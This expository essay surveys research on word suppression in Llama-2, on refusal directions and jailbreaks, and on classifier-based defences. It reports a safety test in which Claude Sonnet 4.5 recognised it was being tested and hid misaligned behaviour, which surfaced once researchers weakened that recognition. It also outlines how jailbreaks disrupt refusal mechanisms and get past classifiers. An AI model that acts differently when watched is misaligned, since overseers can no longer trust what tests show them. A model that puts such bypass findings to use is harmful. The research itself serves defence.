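Wang and colleagues came to think that "understanding" was a poor goal. They imagined a researcher who claims to have a complete explanation of a language model. Asked why a certain jailbreak works, the researcher lists every computation between the prompt and the harmful reply. The list is complete and accurate, but it does not show that the model is safe. In their workshop slides, Wang and colleagues therefore call understanding "instrumental". They wanted researchers to choose a concrete use for an explanation and judge the explanation by how well it serves that use.

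Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since adopted a similar position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour at first, because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers could correct the test even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

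The DeepMind team suggests testing an explanation by using it to make predictions, for example by handcrafting adversarial examples. The California Attack passes this test, regardless of what it implies about a complete explanation.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal. It accepts that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. But it argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. In Llama-2, for example, restoring three heads and four MLPs almost completely fixes the error on one prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge, but nobody can list the other harmless words that would cause it.

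## What word suppression can and cannot tell us about safety refusals

In the forbidden fact task, the prompt bans one harmless word, and Llama-2 answers with another word instead. In a safety refusal, a model declines the whole request, usually because the request is harmful. Its training leads it to refuse even if the prompt contains no rule. Nobody gives it a list of forbidden words, so it has to recognise harm in requests that people can phrase in countless ways.

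Another difference is that Llama-2 has to lower the odds of one particular word to suppress "California", while a model has to raise the odds of an opening such as "I cannot" to refuse a request, whatever the request is about. A head like L18H9, which lowers the odds of the word it attends to, has no obvious role in refusal.

The findings about suppression could still apply to refusals in two ways. First, the same components might produce both. Wang and colleagues did not study refusals, but researchers could test this by patching the 35 suppressing components between a harmful request and a similar harmless one. Second, refusals might depend on different components that are just as fallible, because they respond to cues that usually accompany harm rather than to harm itself. Refusals would then fail on some untested inputs.

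The California Attack causes too much suppression, so Llama-2 withholds a word it should have said. The equivalent for refusals is a model that declines a harmless request because of a suspicious-sounding word. A jailbreak causes the opposite error, where the model gives an answer it should have withheld. *Forbidden Facts* offers little evidence about that error, since the researchers kept only prompts on which the ban had a strong effect.

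### When a ban on a word fails

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) kept the cases where the model used a word it had been told not to use. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model about the size of the smallest Llama-2, on 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the". Rana measured the probability of that answer without a ban, then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers to each prompt, or 40,000 in total.

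When the banned word started with a probability below 20%, 5% of the answers contained it. When it started at 80% or more, 44% did. Rana fitted a logistic curve to these results:

probability of a violation = σ( −2.95 + 2.76 · P₀ )

P₀ is the word's probability without the ban, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The curve rises from about 5% at P₀ = 0 to about 45% at P₀ = 1. It fits the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it, so the model's initial confidence explains only part of the variation.

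Among prompts where the word's probability started at 80% or more, the ban lowered it by 90 percentage points when the model's top answer complied and by only 19 points when it didn't. Some gap is inevitable, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word remains likely. A fall from 95% to 76%, for example, divides the odds by six, so the hundredfold filter in *Forbidden Facts* would have excluded that prompt. The ban made the word more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

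Rana also measured how much each layer's attention heads and MLP add to the banned word's logit. These are the contributions of the last layer for the prompts that started at 80% or more:

| Outcome of the ban | Attention heads | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Success | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Failure | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Whether the ban succeeds or fails, attention suppresses the banned word and the MLP supports it. Attention's contribution differs by 0.4 logits between successful and failed bans, and the MLP's differs by 2.7. Without the ban, the two groups of prompts look nearly identical. So when a ban succeeds, much of its effect in this layer comes from weaker MLP support for the word. Wang and colleagues left the seven MLPs among their 35 components unexplained, and Rana's result suggests that MLPs could account for much of the difference between bans that work and bans that fail.

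Average attention to the banned word is nearly the same in successes (1.2%) and failures (1.1%). Rana also tested whether more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" was a warning sign of failure. This pattern appeared in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison with successes.

This is consistent with the finding that some of Llama-2's suppressor heads attend strongly to the banned word, because Rana averaged over all the heads, and an average can hide a few specialised ones. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) reports such a case in Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the model attended slightly less to words for a concept when the prompt forbade the concept than when the prompt asked for it. But one head in layer 14 gave those words 6.8 percentage points more attention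 when the concept was forbidden.

One study's main question was whether a model that obeys a ban still represents the banned concept internally. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in the model's hidden vectors, for 17 concepts, including white bears and knives. Under a ban, the model stopped naming the concept, but the probes could still detect it. The signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt forbade it, and much weaker when the prompt didn't bring it up. A version of the test that described the concept without naming it gave the same ordering in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT.

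This is partly unsurprising, because a prompt that forbids white bears contains information about white bears, even if it only describes them as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show whether the leftover information helps the model avoid the word, makes a violation more likely, or does nothing.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that telling a model not to mention a word can make the word more likely, an effect they call rebound. In their 5,000 prompts, they put up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the ban and the point where they measure the word's probability. They compare this probability with its value after the longest intervening texts, where the ban should have the least influence. They tested nine models and found the strongest rebound when the intervening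 text was about a related topic. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed almost no rebound.

This comparison can't fully separate the effect of banning the word from the effect of merely mentioning it. Some of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, had also never been trained to follow instructions.

Mann and colleagues examined individual heads only in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by disabling them and measuring the change. Just 15 to 20 of its more than 1,000 heads account for at least 80% of the rebound, in which the banned word becomes more likely. Similarly, 15 components produce about 80% of the suppression in Llama-2. These results suggest that a few dozen parts can account for most of a model's response to a banned word, whether that response makes the word more or less likely. The similar numbers don't show that the two teams found the same mechanism, because the teams studied opposite effects and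 used different methods. Disabling a head also changes everything that depends on it, which the first-order patching used on Llama-2 prevents.

### One refusal direction, many components

By contrast, the best-known result about refusals seems at first to suggest a very simple mechanism. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, including all three sizes of Llama-2-chat. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Removing it made the models refuse harmful requests far less often, and adding more of it made them refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

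A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers. The dot product measures how strongly a vector contains that pattern: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Since the residual stream is a sum of contributions, the strength of the refusal direction is a sum as well:

d · ( r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ) = d · r₁ + d · r₂ + … + d · rₙ

Suppose three attention heads contribute 4, 2 and 1 along the refusal direction, and an MLP contributes −2, for a total of 5. If later layers respond only to this total, their response doesn't depend on which components contributed or what each one reacted to. One head might have reacted to a dangerous substance and another to the phrasing of the request. A single direction can therefore control refusal even when many dissimilar components write to it.

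Word suppression has the same structure. The logit of "California" is the dot product of the final, rescaled vector with one row of the unembedding matrix W. That row is also a direction, and the components that directly lower the logit do so by reducing the vector's projection onto it. These components differ in what they respond to and how, but they all lower the same logit, so suppression can involve many components and still act along a single direction.

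The refusal direction is involved in refusing many different requests, whereas each banned word has its own row in W. Llama-2 might also have a direction in earlier layers that marks a word as forbidden, whatever the word is, but *Forbidden Facts* does not report a search for one. Such a direction would support the researchers' suspicion that they had described the model in the wrong "basis".

Researchers have begun to identify the components that write to the refusal direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, examined four open models, treating each layer's attention and each MLP as one component. They considered only components before the layer where they measured the direction. Ten to 13 of these, or 28% to 48%, were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of changing the direction itself. In two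 of the models, the remaining components could still weakly influence refusal, which suggests some redundancy.

Attention supplied most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests, while some MLPs worked against refusal. The components also made their largest contributions in different coordinates of the residual stream, so they were not all writing the same vector. The percentages are higher than the 3.3% of components that suffice for suppression in Llama-2, but the figures are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues counted every attention head separately. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) does rank individual heads by how much they contribute to a direction that several kinds of refusal share, but it does not describe the full circuit.

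Other studies question whether only one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety but also incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

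Even so, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues conclude that a shared core of internal features controls refusal in general and that more specialised features shape its form. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left many of the other kinds in place, so a single direction summarises safety refusals well but not refusal as a whole.

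Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. Arditi and colleagues found that adding certain strings of text to a harmful request interferes with the refusal direction. These results give some support to the second way the suppression findings might carry over. The refusal signal may be simple, but it depends on components that can respond wrongly to unusual inputs, and here the error does release an answer the model should have withheld.

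### Checks outside the model

If a ban depends on heuristics, success on familiar inputs is weak evidence that it will work on unfamiliar ones. That is a reason to check a model's output separately, as Rana recommends for critical uses. Checking for single words is easy. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the game Taboo in Italian, describing a target word without using five forbidden ones. Using 194 cards, they compared several ways of enforcing the ban.

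With the forbidden words listed in the prompt, Gemma-3-4b followed the rules on 91.2% of the cards. GPT-OSS-20B did so on 97.4% when it could reason first and 72.2% when it could not. Using software to block the forbidden words and their relatives during generation raised Gemma's score to 98.5%. With the same blocking, GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning scored 92.3%, but nearly all its errors involved the target word, which the software didn't block. Steering Gemma's internal representations away from the forbidden words gave a score of only 55.7%, compared with 34.0% when there was no ban.

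A word list can't catch every harmful answer, so developers use classifiers, which are often language models with heuristics of their own. Tony Wang and Nir Shavit, from the *Forbidden Facts* team, later worked on *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether defences could stop models from helping a user make a bomb. An answer counted as a failure only if it gave detailed, usable help that went beyond Wikipedia. Safety training, further training against known attacks, and existing classifiers each failed against at least one type of attack.

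The team's own classifier, which examined both the request and the reply, was more robust. Participants in a public challenge found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used these to improve the classifier. One of 321 existing jailbreaks still defeated it consistently. The existing classifier built on the strongest model failed completely against text designed to mislead classifiers, though it withstood every other attack the team tried on it. A check outside the model can evidently still rely on faulty heuristics, but it helps because an attacker must defeat two systems, which may fail on different inputs.

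Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, tests a layered system of this kind. A probe that takes little compute reads Claude's internal activations during every conversation. Suspicious exchanges go to a more thorough check, which combines the probe with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The probe and the classifier caught different things in testing. If a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, as Zhao and colleagues found, a probe may detect a jailbreak that the model's own refusal mechanism misses.

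In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that consistently extracted detailed answers to all the dangerous test questions. The system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use, so its robustness did not come from blocking everything that looked suspicious. It requires about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% more for the first version.

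These are a company's results for its own system, and failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Systems did become harder to break over the institute's two years of testing. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's testers went from needing minutes to find a universal jailbreak to needing several hours across model generations. But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

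Protection varies greatly between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a July test of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. Wang and colleagues had hoped that more capable models might have simpler mechanisms. Whether or not they do, the recent gains in robustness came from targeted investment by companies, including separate classifiers around the model, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI.
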